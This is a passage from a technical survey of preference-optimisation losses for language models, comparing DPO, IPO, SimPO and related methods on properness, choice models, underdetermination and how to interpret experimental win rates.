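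This result conflicts with an example in the IPO paper, which has four options and a uniform reference policy. The first option beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 DPO favours the first option, because of its 99% win rate against the second, while IPO favours the fourth. But the fourth has an average win rate of 69%, against 50% for the first (counting a comparison of an option with itself as a half). If every pair is equally common, both losses must favour the fourth. The reported difference probably comes from how the pairs were sampled or from incomplete training.

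The paper's simpler illustration is correct. The data contain one comparison for each pair of three options, and the three results are consistent with a single ranking. In the paper's simulations, DPO put all the probability on the top option for every τ tested. At IPO's minimum, the log-ratio gaps, in units of 1/(2τ), are 2/3 between neighbours and 4/3 between the best and the worst. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives the three options probabilities of 0.448, 0.321 and 0.230.

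### The objection that IPO's loss rises again

In that illustration, the gap between the best option and the worst is above 1, where (h − 1)² increases with h. Training on this pair therefore pushes the two closer together, even though the model already ranks them correctly. Zhou and colleagues object to this, and their framework allows only losses that keep falling as the chosen response's lead grows. They point out that non-monotonic losses have long caused trouble in supervised learning.

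The objection holds for ordinary classification, where a prediction far on the correct side of the boundary needs no correction. But IPO is meant to limit the gap h, and it needs the rising part of the loss to do so when the same response wins every recorded comparison. If the loss were zero for every h above 1, any such gap would fit those comparisons perfectly, even one that takes the policy far from the reference. For a single pair whose preference rate p is strictly between 0 and 100%, this change would leave the minimum at 2p − 1.

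### One family of losses

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family of losses. Each applies some function f to h, so that f(h) is what the formulas above call ψ(−h). Tang and colleagues regard reward modelling as binary classification, for which statisticians have studied many losses, and turn each of those losses into a training method. Their examples of losses not yet used for preference training are the exponential loss, the truncated squared loss (IPO's loss without the rising part) and the Savage loss. They describe the family as convex, but the Savage loss isn't, because it levels off at 1 when the chosen response is far behind the rejected one.

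They prove that the policy minimising any such loss is also the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward that minimises the same loss. This guarantees that training targets the right policy for the inferred reward, but that reward may itself be wrong, as it is for the squared loss when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

They also require f′(0) to be negative, which is related to whether the loss recovers the direction of a preference. At h = 0 the expected loss has slope (2p − 1) · f′(0). This slope is negative when p is above one half, so if f is convex, the minimum must lie at a positive gap. RRHF's loss has a kink at zero, so it has no slope there and can fail to recover even the direction.

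Close to the reference policy, losses with positive curvature at zero resemble IPO's. Tang and colleagues expand f around h = 0 and find that a method with penalty weight β behaves like IPO with weight β · f″(0)/|f′(0)|. The factor is 1 for the exponential loss and ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO at a given β should be compared with IPO at half that β. For a 60–40 preference, the recovered gap is 0.200 with the squared loss, 0.203 with the exponential and 0.405 with the logistic. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the variants achieved similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference policy, although the best β differed.

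### The case for the squared loss

The losses differ more at wider gaps. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses how well a policy performs when training brings its loss close to the minimum but not all the way. The paper's bound on the policy's distance from the best policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy's responses and on the loss's curvature. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a policy can be far from the best one even when its loss is close to the minimum. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 at every gap, whereas the logistic loss's curvature falls from 0.25 at h = 0 to 0.0066 at h = 5 and keeps falling exponentially.

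They tested the prediction by training a language model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. With the logistic loss, the quality of the summaries improved for about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it improved about as quickly and then remained stable. At the end of training, the average gap in log ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. With DPO's β of 0.1, a gap of 73 means a predicted preference of 99.9%, which is much more certain than human judgements of summaries usually are.

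The theory supports the squared loss less strongly than the experiment does. It assumes that one policy in the model class minimises the loss for every pair at once, and it measures success by the distance from that policy. For the squared loss, such a policy exists only if the probability of choosing B is ½ plus half the difference between two scores. Bradley–Terry preferences generally break this rule, as the gaps of 0.462, 0.462 and 0.762 did. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption might fail and that the linear model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. They also give a version of the theorem that needs the assumption to hold only approximately. High curvature helps training find the squared loss's minimum accurately, but that minimum does not represent the true rewards. A developer may still prefer a stable policy with compressed rewards to an unstable one trained with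 a loss that would recover the true rewards given unlimited data.

### A choice model with abstention

So far the recovered gap has counted as correct if it matches the Bradley–Terry model. Zhou and colleagues allow a much wider range of choice models, including ones in which people may decline to choose. They build on Doignon and Falmagne's 1974 theory of choice, which assumes a continuous range of options. To apply it to a finite list of responses, Zhou and colleagues add simple lotteries, which show a person one response with probability α and another otherwise. They also impose rules on when people are willing to compare two options and on how the strengths of preferences combine. For example, if people looking for an indoor activity in Seoul prefer both a zoo and a maze to a library, and never abstain from either choice, the rules require that they also not abstain from choosing between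 the zoo and the maze. Together, these assumptions imply that every response has a utility u, and that the probability of choosing y over y′ is F(u(y) − u(y′)) for some increasing function F. The probabilities F(z) and F(−z) may sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of abstaining. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which F is the sigmoid and nobody abstains.

### Any increasing loss with any choice model?

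Zhou and colleagues call Theorem 4.3 their main result. It says that for any strictly increasing ψ and any strictly increasing function F̃ from scores to probabilities, some strictly proper loss for two outcomes has partial losses ℓ_0 and ℓ_1 with

ψ(z) = ℓ_0(F̃(z)).

They conclude that designers can choose the loss ψ without worrying about how people choose, and that ψ need not be convex.

The proof constructs the proper loss. Let q = F̃(−h) be the predicted probability that A beats B. If B wins, the loss is ℓ_0(q), which must equal ψ(−h), so this partial loss is already fixed. If A wins, the loss is ℓ_1(q). For smooth losses, the earlier condition for properness says that

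ℓ_1′(q) = −[(1 − q)/q] · ℓ_0′(q),

and integrating gives ℓ_1. Nothing in this construction requires ψ to be convex.

The theorem is correct, but training on preference data doesn't use the loss it supplies. DPO-style data always list the chosen response first. When A wins, training swaps the two responses and uses ψ(h), so it never uses ℓ_1. This matches the theorem's loss only if ℓ_1(F̃(−h)) equals ψ(h) for every gap h, up to a constant. The two match for DPO, where the loss is symmetric.

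A direct calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what can go wrong. Let both ψ and F̃ be the sigmoid. Then ℓ_0(q) = q, and the construction gives ℓ_1(q) = q − log q. This is a strictly proper loss. If A's true chance of winning is a, the expected loss is q − a · log q, which is lowest at q = a. Training on chosen-first pairs instead minimises

p · σ(−h) + (1 − p) · σ(h) = p − (2p − 1) · σ(h).

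This is the expected absolute loss from the earlier discussion of properness, so the gap grows without limit whenever p is above one half. If p is one half, every gap gives the same loss. The table compares the two expected losses when people prefer B 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of 1.

| Gap h | Expected loss in training | Expected proper loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.686 |
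| 1 | 0.393 | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.272 | 1.353 |
| No limit | 0.269 | infinite |

The difference comes from A's wins. The proper loss for a win by A is 5.01 at h = 5 and rises steadily with the gap, so A's wins eventually stop the gap from widening. The loss used in training is 0.993 at the same gap and cannot exceed 1, so A's wins have almost no effect.

A developer could use the theorem's loss by ordering the two responses without regard to which one won, then applying ℓ_0 or ℓ_1 depending on the winner. In the example, this puts the minimum at h = 1. But the method would then need two formulas instead of DPO's one.

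### Which losses pass

With chosen-first data, ψ itself determines the choice probabilities that training can recover. By the condition at the start of this discussion, the odds implied by a gap h are ψ′(h)/ψ′(−h), so a designer can't choose the link separately. This is Reid and Williamson's formula again. A smooth loss matches the Bradley–Terry model at every gap only if

ψ′(h) = e^h · ψ′(−h).

A loss does not have to be convex to recover the strength of a preference. The Savage loss, ψ(z) = σ(z)², is not convex, but its slope, 2σ(z)² · σ(−z), meets the condition, and its expected loss has a single minimum, at the log-odds. Without the square, the sigmoid loss drives every gap to infinity.

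Losses that recover the same gap can still respond very differently to a surprising result. Suppose the model puts B ahead by 5 and A wins. That comparison narrows the gap with strength 148 under the exponential loss, 0.99 under the logistic loss and 0.013 under the Savage loss. A weak response is useful if annotators sometimes click the wrong button, but it also means training corrects the model's confident mistakes very slowly.

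The non-convex loss that Zhou and colleagues try in a small experiment recovers the strength of weaker preferences only. With their parameter set to 3, it recovers half the log-odds for preferences of up to 69%, and beyond that the gap grows without limit.

### SimPO's margin

SimPO subtracts a margin γ from the gap h, so its loss is −log σ(h − γ). Zhou and colleagues justify the margin by adding a constant to one of the two partial losses, which shifts the link but keeps the loss proper. For γ ≥ 0, the result fits their choice model with F(z) = σ(z − γ). They compare the margin to home advantage in sports statistics.

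The comparison shows why the justification doesn't carry over to training. A home team has its advantage before the match begins, whereas SimPO applies the margin to whichever response won. Over both orders, the expected loss is

p · log(1 + e^(γ − h)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(γ + h)),

and its minimum satisfies

p/(1 − p) = σ(γ + h)/σ(γ − h).

The right side increases with h, so each preference rate still has its own gap and, unlike the sigmoid loss, this loss is strictly proper for this link. But with γ = 1, a preference of 73.1% gives a gap of 1.65 instead of 1, and 88.1% gives 2.88 instead of 2. These gaps aren't additive, because two gaps of 1.65 add up to 3.30, not 2.88. SimPO's margin therefore causes the same kind of conflict as IPO's squared loss, and under the Bradley–Terry model the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the data contain. AlphaPO uses the same margin and has the same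 problem, although its generator corresponds to a proper loss.

The margin doesn't recover the true gap even if people choose as F(z) = σ(z − γ) predicts. Suppose the true gap is 1 in favour of B, and γ = 1. People then choose B 50% of the time, choose A 12% of the time and abstain otherwise. If the dataset leaves out the abstentions, B wins 81% of the recorded comparisons. Fitting the ordinary logistic loss to this rate gives a gap of 1.43, and fitting SimPO's loss gives 2.21.

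## Why a proper loss may still miss the target

Properness determines where the expected loss is lowest when comparisons are unlimited and the model can represent any policy. Real training meets neither condition, so DPO can end far from its target even though its divergence and pairwise loss are both proper.

### Responses nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A, B and C are sensible answers, D is gibberish, and the data compare only A with B. Let β be 1.

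| Response | In the data | Reference | Reward | Target | Another minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.300 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.027 |
| B | yes | 0.300 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.073 |
| C | no | 0.300 | 1 | 0.421 | 0.010 |
| D | no | 0.100 | −3 | 0.003 | 0.890 |

Both policies make B about 2.7 times as probable as A, so both predict that people choose B 73.1% of the time. They therefore have the same expected DPO loss, 0.582, which is the lowest possible. But the RLHF objective, reward minus KL penalty, is 0.66 for the target and −4.33 for the policy that mostly writes gibberish.

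Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem *likelihood underdetermination*. Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient is also close to zero once the gap between the two log-probabilities is wide, so if both probabilities have fallen, the loss does little to raise them again.

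In practice, the probabilities of chosen responses often fall and keep falling. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO for four epochs on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that had become less probable after the first epoch, 99.6% became less probable again in every later epoch. With a much smaller Qwen model and another dataset, the figure was 36%.

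In the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Cho points out that a loss on a fixed set of pairs doesn't push the model to make a good response more likely than arbitrary other text. Cho suggests drawing the pairs from the model being trained, and calls the result a "proper" loss. It isn't proper in the statistical sense, because the policy influences which pairs it is scored on. Suppose responses A and B have equal reference probabilities, β = 1, and people prefer B 88% of the time. The target policy gives B a probability of 88%, but Cho's loss is lowest at about 75%. A pair of identical responses always has a loss of log 2, so the policy can lower its expected loss by making pairs that contain both responses more common.

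### A penalty that covers only the data

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, keep the reward used in DPO's derivation but sum the KL penalty, π · log(π/π_ref), over only the responses in the data. The usual steps still lead to the same loss.

This partial sum is not a divergence, because a policy can make it negative by cutting the probabilities of the observed responses. In the four-response example, the optimum is (0.041, 0.110, 0.849, 0), where the penalty is −0.19. All the probability that A and B lose goes to C. Asadi and colleagues prove that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as that of an observed response, the optimum gives the observed response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. This condition usually holds, because the data contain perhaps two of a vast number of possible responses.

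Pipano and colleagues extend both results to f-divergences. They show that the full problem and the restricted one lead to the same f-DPO loss for every DPO-inducing f (Lemma 1). They also replace 1/e with c, the ratio at which f is smallest, provided that this minimum is unique and c is at most 1 (Lemma 2). For χPO, c is about 0.567. They call f *displacement-resistant* if its minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more, as it is for SquaredPO's function, ½(log u)².

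The trouble with this criterion is that a divergence doesn't determine its f. Adding a multiple of u − 1 to f changes neither the divergence, since the ratios average to 1 under the reference policy, nor the f-DPO loss, since the extra constant in f′ cancels. The function u log u − u + 1 therefore also gives KL and leads to DPO, but its minimum is at 1. This changes the restricted optimum in the example to (0.110, 0.300, 0.590, 0), where B keeps all of its reference probability. By this criterion, DPO is thus prone or resistant to displacement depending on how one writes the same divergence. Conversely, adding u − 1 to SquaredPO's function moves its minimum to 0.567, the same as χPO's.

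The lemmas show that the loss allows large falls, but not that one loss causes larger falls than another, because training may settle on any of the policies that minimise the loss. If SquaredPO does better, its gradients are probably the reason. Pipano and colleagues suggest such a mechanism, in which SquaredPO's coefficient β/u grows as a response becomes less probable.

The reference policy still affects DPO in practice, even though the penalty is missing. Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several values of β and estimated the full KL divergence from 32 sampled responses to each test prompt. They found that larger values of β gave smaller divergences, and they think little in training pushes probability towards responses quite unlike those in the data. That depends on how neural networks generalise, and the loss doesn't guarantee it. Their remedy adds constraints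 on how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses may move from the reference, and it beat plain DPO on a standard chat benchmark with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### Putting the missing responses back

The method of Guo and colleagues, PRO, starts from a rearrangement of the logistic loss. For one pair with implicit reward gap h and preference rate p, the expected loss is

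−p · log σ(h) − (1 − p) · log σ(−h) = −(p − ½) · h − ½ log σ(h) − ½ log σ(−h),

because log σ(h) − log σ(−h) equals h. Only the first term on the right involves people's choices. The other two are lowest at h = 0, so they hold the two log ratios together. If they covered every pair of possible responses, only the reference policy would minimise them. They need no human labels, so a developer is free to compute them for responses nobody has judged. Ordinary DPO computes them only for the labelled pairs, and Guo and colleagues trace the underdetermination to this shortcut.

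They prove that, at an optimum with the full regulariser, every response outside the data has the same ratio of trained to reference probability. Labelled responses that win more than half of their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that win fewer than half have a lower one. Such an optimum may not exist, but it does if the regulariser has enough weight.

Nobody can sum over all texts, so PRO bundles the unlabelled ones into a single "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. One version is equivalent to DPO with invented ties between each labelled response and the hyper response. If the labelled responses get half of the sampling weight in the four-response example, B rises from 0.300 to 0.373, A falls to 0.234, and C and D together keep 0.39. If the data held a single judgement in B's favour, DPO's gap would grow without limit, but with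 the invented ties it would stop at 1.06.

Even with unlimited real comparisons of A and B, the invented ties reduce the fitted gap from 1 to 0.47. Giving the labelled responses 90% of the weight raises it to 0.88. The pairwise loss is still proper, but some of the data it fits are invented.

The bundle also does not fix the split between C and D, so gibberish could receive the entire 0.39. Guo and colleagues reply that most unlabelled texts start out extremely improbable and that the bundle's total is fixed. But for long responses, the bundle holds nearly all the probability before and after training. Fixing its total therefore stops the labelled responses' total probability from falling but hardly limits which unlabelled texts gain probability.

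In experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's answers grew sharply longer during training and its win rate fell. Under PRO, both length and win rate stayed steady. KTO, which scores responses individually, should be free of underdetermination, yet the average length of its answers grew from 114 to 236. Longer answers alone are therefore weak evidence of underdetermination. On a second model and dataset, with each method at its best β, PRO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2% and DPO's was 18.4%.

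### Models that cannot fit every comparison

Many datasets contain one pair of responses per prompt, judged once. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that, for such data, the minimisers of any valid f-DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If trained models still stay near the reference, the cause must lie outside the loss, such as in early stopping, weight decay or the limits of the architecture.

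All of these restrict which policies training can reach. Hu and colleagues prove that within a restricted set, the policy that minimises the DPO loss can differ from the one that solves the RLHF problem. They demonstrate this in an example with three responses and an added penalty on the squared size of the policy. The two methods gave the same policy without the penalty and increasingly different policies as it grew. Some of that difference may only reflect scale, because the two objectives are measured in different units and the same penalty can carry different weight in each.

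A cleaner demonstration is the example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, restated here with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The reference policy is uniform, and the model has a single adjustable number θ. It gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so it can raise B relative to A only by lowering C. Every pair appears in the data, and the comparisons are unlimited. These are the results for β = 1:

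| Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF within this class | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between A and B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Savage loss, same 90% | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

In the fourth row, training mostly fits people's preference for B over A. This raises the probability of B and lowers that of C, the best response, so the average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF with the correct reward could never do worse than the reference policy, because it can always keep that policy. The Savage loss is also strictly proper, and it leads to a slightly different compromise.

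The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each response in the data. It allows only corrections that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged, at least near the reference policy. In this example, the correction must be the same for B and C. A correction of 1.5 for both fits all three reward gaps exactly at θ = −0.5/β, however often each pair occurs. This is the RLHF solution when β is large. At β = 1, it gives θ = −0.5, while the RLHF solution is at about θ = −1.

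In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general preference data and then answered questions from many academic subjects. It answered 25% correctly before this training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO.

### When people's choices do not follow Bradley–Terry

Even an unrestricted model can fail to fit the comparisons if the choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73.1% of the time. No policy can reproduce this cycle.

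Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, use a 1957 theorem by Ford to describe what DPO returns instead. DPO has exactly one optimum if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. In this optimum, each response's probability is its reference probability times its strength raised to the power 1/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The strengths reproduce every response's number of wins, just as DPO's scores reproduced average win rates under independent sampling.

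In the symmetrical cycle, every response wins half of its comparisons, so all the strengths are equal and DPO returns the reference policy. DPO then predicts 50% for every pair and has an expected loss of 0.693, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.582. If the data contain three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the implicit rewards become 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. This ranks A above C even though people prefer C to A. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that such cycles are unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model and make a ranking by that model's strengths less informative.

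Holliday and colleagues report that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset that collects many people's views of the same responses, meet Ford's condition. A dataset that compares each response only once never meets it, because the rejected response in each pair has no wins.

Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even without a cycle, and the choice of proper loss can then determine which response ranks first. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75% and B to C 95%, and all pairs are equally common. The logistic loss ties A and B, because both win the same share of their comparisons. The Savage loss puts A ahead by 0.18. The exponential loss puts B ahead by 0.12, once its scores are doubled to match the Bradley–Terry scale. All three losses are strictly proper, but they weigh errors on the lopsided B–C comparison differently.

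The model also fails when it pools annotators with different rewards. Suppose that for 70% of annotators B's reward is higher than A's by 1, and for the other 30% A's is higher by 5. The average reward favours A by 0.8, but people choose B 51% of the time, and DPO reproduces that figure. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO's probability ratios still follow the order of average win rates, which does not directly reflect how strong people's preferences are.

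A richer choice model could represent cyclic preferences, but fitting it by maximum likelihood would mean giving up the convenience of a convex loss. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can exhibit intransitive preferences.

### What a falling probability is evidence of

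The probability of chosen responses can fall even when the loss is strictly proper. For example, the gibberish policy minimises DPO's strictly proper loss while cutting B to a quarter of its reference probability. Such a drop is therefore not in itself evidence that the loss is improper, though researchers often treat it as a symptom of a faulty loss.

Sometimes the drop is correct. If C's reward in the four-response example were 3 instead of 1, the exact RLHF target would lower B's probability from 0.300 to 0.114, although people prefer B in the only comparison made. B's reward would then be below β log Z, as in the original three-response example.

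Other critics assume a different target. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, a broad family of losses including DPO and IPO cannot improve a policy on some prompts without worsening it on prompts where it was already ideal. One such ideal is the preference-matching policy, which is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If this is also the reference policy, minimising the DPO loss at β = 1 gives (0.016, 0.117, 0.867), which about halves B's probability but is the target DPO was derived to reach.

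Conversely, the probabilities of chosen responses can look fine under an improper loss. When all pairs of the original three responses are compared, the absolute loss moves all the probability to C, the response people choose most often. A better test of the loss is a small problem with known choice rates, where every response appears in the comparisons and the model is unrestricted. DPO passes this test and the absolute loss fails it. If a loss passes but probabilities still collapse in a real model, the developer should sample from the trained policy to see where the probability went, and retrain with the pairs in different proportions to see if the result changes.

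## What experiments show about departures from KL

Most experiments on these methods report a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to a rival's. Win rate does not measure properness, which concerns whether training returns the policy that the objective defines. A method with an improper loss can have a higher win rate than one with a proper loss.

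In the running example, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. Suppose that every pair is equally common, that training reaches the minimum of each loss, and that the judge shares the annotators' Bradley–Terry preferences. Distance in the table is the amount of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other.

| Pairwise loss, with the KL implicit reward | Resulting policy (A, B, C) | Distance from the KL target | Win rate against the reference |
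|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 0 | 63% |
| Exponential | (0.325, 0.322, 0.353) | 0.18 | 57% |
| Logistic with a margin of 1 | (0.080, 0.224, 0.697) | 0.17 | 69% |
| Absolute | (0, 0, 1) | 0.47 | 76% |

The absolute loss is improper. Its policy ends up furthest from the target but has the highest win rate, and it would beat DPO's exact target 64% of the time. Win rate doesn't include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so a method that ignores that penalty has an advantage.

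A second difficulty is that many datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, and on such data the logistic loss has no finite minimiser. Experiments on these datasets therefore compare policies partway through optimisation, at a point that depends on the learning rate, β and the number of steps as well as on the loss.

### Diversity and calibration

The oldest of these experiments date from 2023 and use models that are small by current standards. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. f-DPO achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy than PPO, although PPO trained directly on the classifier's reward. Entropy, a measure of variety, was lowest in text from the reverse-KL model and highest in text from the forward-KL model.

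They then trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Accuracy here is presumably the share of test comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher implicit reward.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct word pairs, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
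| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

To two decimal places, all six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of only 256 comparisons. If so, the number of correct comparisons was 172 for reverse KL and 171 for Jensen–Shannon. The standard error of each accuracy would be about three percentage points, so the 13-point gap between reverse and forward KL is probably real, but the order of the three alpha divergences could be chance. Wang and colleagues report one accuracy per divergence, without error bars.

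They interpret the results as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. But forward KL's accuracy is barely above chance, so training under it may have changed the model very little. Under forward KL, a chosen response's implicit reward can rise only from −β to 0, however much probability the response gains. With a β of 0.1, that is a rise of at most 0.1, so most of any sizeable reward gap has to come from making the rejected response less probable. Figures for the model before preference training would help to show whether the model trained under forward KL kept its diversity while learning the preferences or hardly learned them.

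Wang and colleagues also measured *calibration error*, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error grew during training, and a larger β limited the growth. They prove that, under KL, training can raise the error by at most 2√(2·KL), averaged over prompts. Since the error cannot exceed 1, this bound is uninformative when the divergence is above 1/8 for every prompt. DPO's target in the running example has a divergence of 0.323.

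Calibration is more closely related to properness than win rate is, but the result depends on which probability is checked. Wang and colleagues seem to have computed confidence from the model's scores for the two responses. If those scores are the policy's own probabilities, even a policy that matched DPO's target exactly would look miscalibrated, because the target gives B 62% of the combined probability of A and B, while people choose B over A 73% of the time. A calibration test of the pairwise loss should instead apply the sigmoid to the difference in implicit rewards, which gives 73%.

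### Longer training

The case for χPO and SquaredPO rests more on how well they perform as training continues than on their peak performance. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. After one, two and four passes through the data, the models summarised 512 held-out posts, and GPT-4 compared these summaries with those from the model before this training.

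| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.2 ± 0.8% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 48.3 ± 1.1% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

DPO clearly deteriorates, χPO deteriorates slightly and SquaredPO stays level. The probabilities of chosen responses follow a similar pattern. Under SquaredPO, only 4.2% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with nearly all under DPO. With Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on another dataset, the share was 1.6% under SquaredPO and 36% under DPO.

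None of the methods improved the model much, though. The highest win rate is 51.8%, and an unchanged model would score 50%. SquaredPO's stability may therefore mean that the model learned the preferences without being damaged, or just that it stayed close to its starting point.

The choice of β makes the second explanation more plausible. Pipano and colleagues set β to 0.01 for all three methods, a common choice for DPO. At that value, a reward gap of 1 requires the log ratios of the two responses to differ by 100 under DPO, but SquaredPO only requires the rejected response's log ratio to fall by about 3.4. SquaredPO's gradient therefore fades after a modest change in the policy, while DPO's is still close to full strength. With β at about 0.3, DPO would reach the same gap with the same change in log ratio. χPO is also more strongly regularised than DPO at a given β, since near the reference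 policy it behaves like DPO with β doubled.

Pipano and colleagues say they did not tune the settings for SquaredPO, and suggest that tuning might let it overtake DPO after one pass. In the longer runs, the untuned settings may have put DPO at a disadvantage instead. Repeating the comparison with DPO at several larger values of β would show how much of the difference comes from the divergence. They also mention ten random seeds, probably for sampling or judging answers, since they do not describe repeating the training.

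Even so, χPO's result is in the direction Huang and colleagues predicted when they designed it to resist over-optimisation. The result doesn't test their guarantee, because the guarantee requires the compared responses to come from the reference policy, and the summaries in this dataset are older than Llama 3.

On general benchmarks, the three methods were nearly indistinguishable after one pass. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers to 805 prompts with those of a strong baseline. Adjusted for answer length, the win rates were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO, with margins of error of about half a point. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions on a ten-point scale, the methods scored 7.92, 7.90 and 7.93, in the same order.

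SquaredPO is the method whose loss can have several minimisers, only one of which is the target, yet it kept the highest win rate after four passes. This is a good reason not to treat win rates as evidence of target recovery.

### Tuning the shape of the reward

Gupta and colleagues tested AlphaPO, which replaces SimPO's logarithm with a power, on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the model to be trained wrote five responses. A separate reward model, either PairRM or ArmoRM, ranked them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 without the length adjustment.

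| Model and source of rankings | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 36.8% | 36.9% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B, PairRM | 22.2% | 31.1% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 45.6% | 46.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 65.8% | 67.4% | 65.9% |

With the length adjustment, AlphaPO also scores higher than SimPO on Gemma 2, by 74.1% to 73.7%. On Llama 3, it scores 45.4% to SimPO's 42.1% with PairRM's rankings, and 53.0% to 51.7% with ArmoRM's. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, AlphaPO's lead over SimPO on Mistral shrinks to 0.2 percentage points (21.7% to 21.5%).

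With 805 prompts, sampling alone gives each AlpacaEval win rate a standard error of around 1.7 points. The gains with PairRM's rankings look meaningful, while the differences with ArmoRM's could easily be noise. AlphaPO also has one more parameter to tune than SimPO, α, and is identical to SimPO when α = 0. Choosing α by benchmark score therefore guarantees a score at least as high as SimPO's with the same other settings, even if α has no real effect.

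There is nevertheless a plausible mechanism. Gupta and colleagues work through an example with one-token responses, where the chosen response has log-probability −1 and the rejected one −2. They describe a parameter that affects only the rejected response, but their figures fit one that raises both probabilities at the same rate. For such a parameter, the gradient has size 1.26 at α = 0 and about 2 × 10^−8 at α = 2. If the log-probabilities are swapped, so that the model ranks the pair wrongly, the sizes are 3.41 and 383. A large positive α thus produces almost no gradient on pairs that the model already ranks correctly and a very large one on the rest. In their experiments on Mistral, the probabilities of chosen responses moved most when α was near zero and less when it was far from zero in either direction. The best AlpacaEval score came at a slightly positive α.

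This comparison cannot show whether replacing the logarithm makes the loss improper. Every α corresponds to a proper loss when only differences between implicit rewards matter, and AlphaPO and SimPO share the margin that distorts those differences. The data also don't measure how strong a preference is, because they record only which responses the reward model ranked first and last.

### Learned objectives with a known reward

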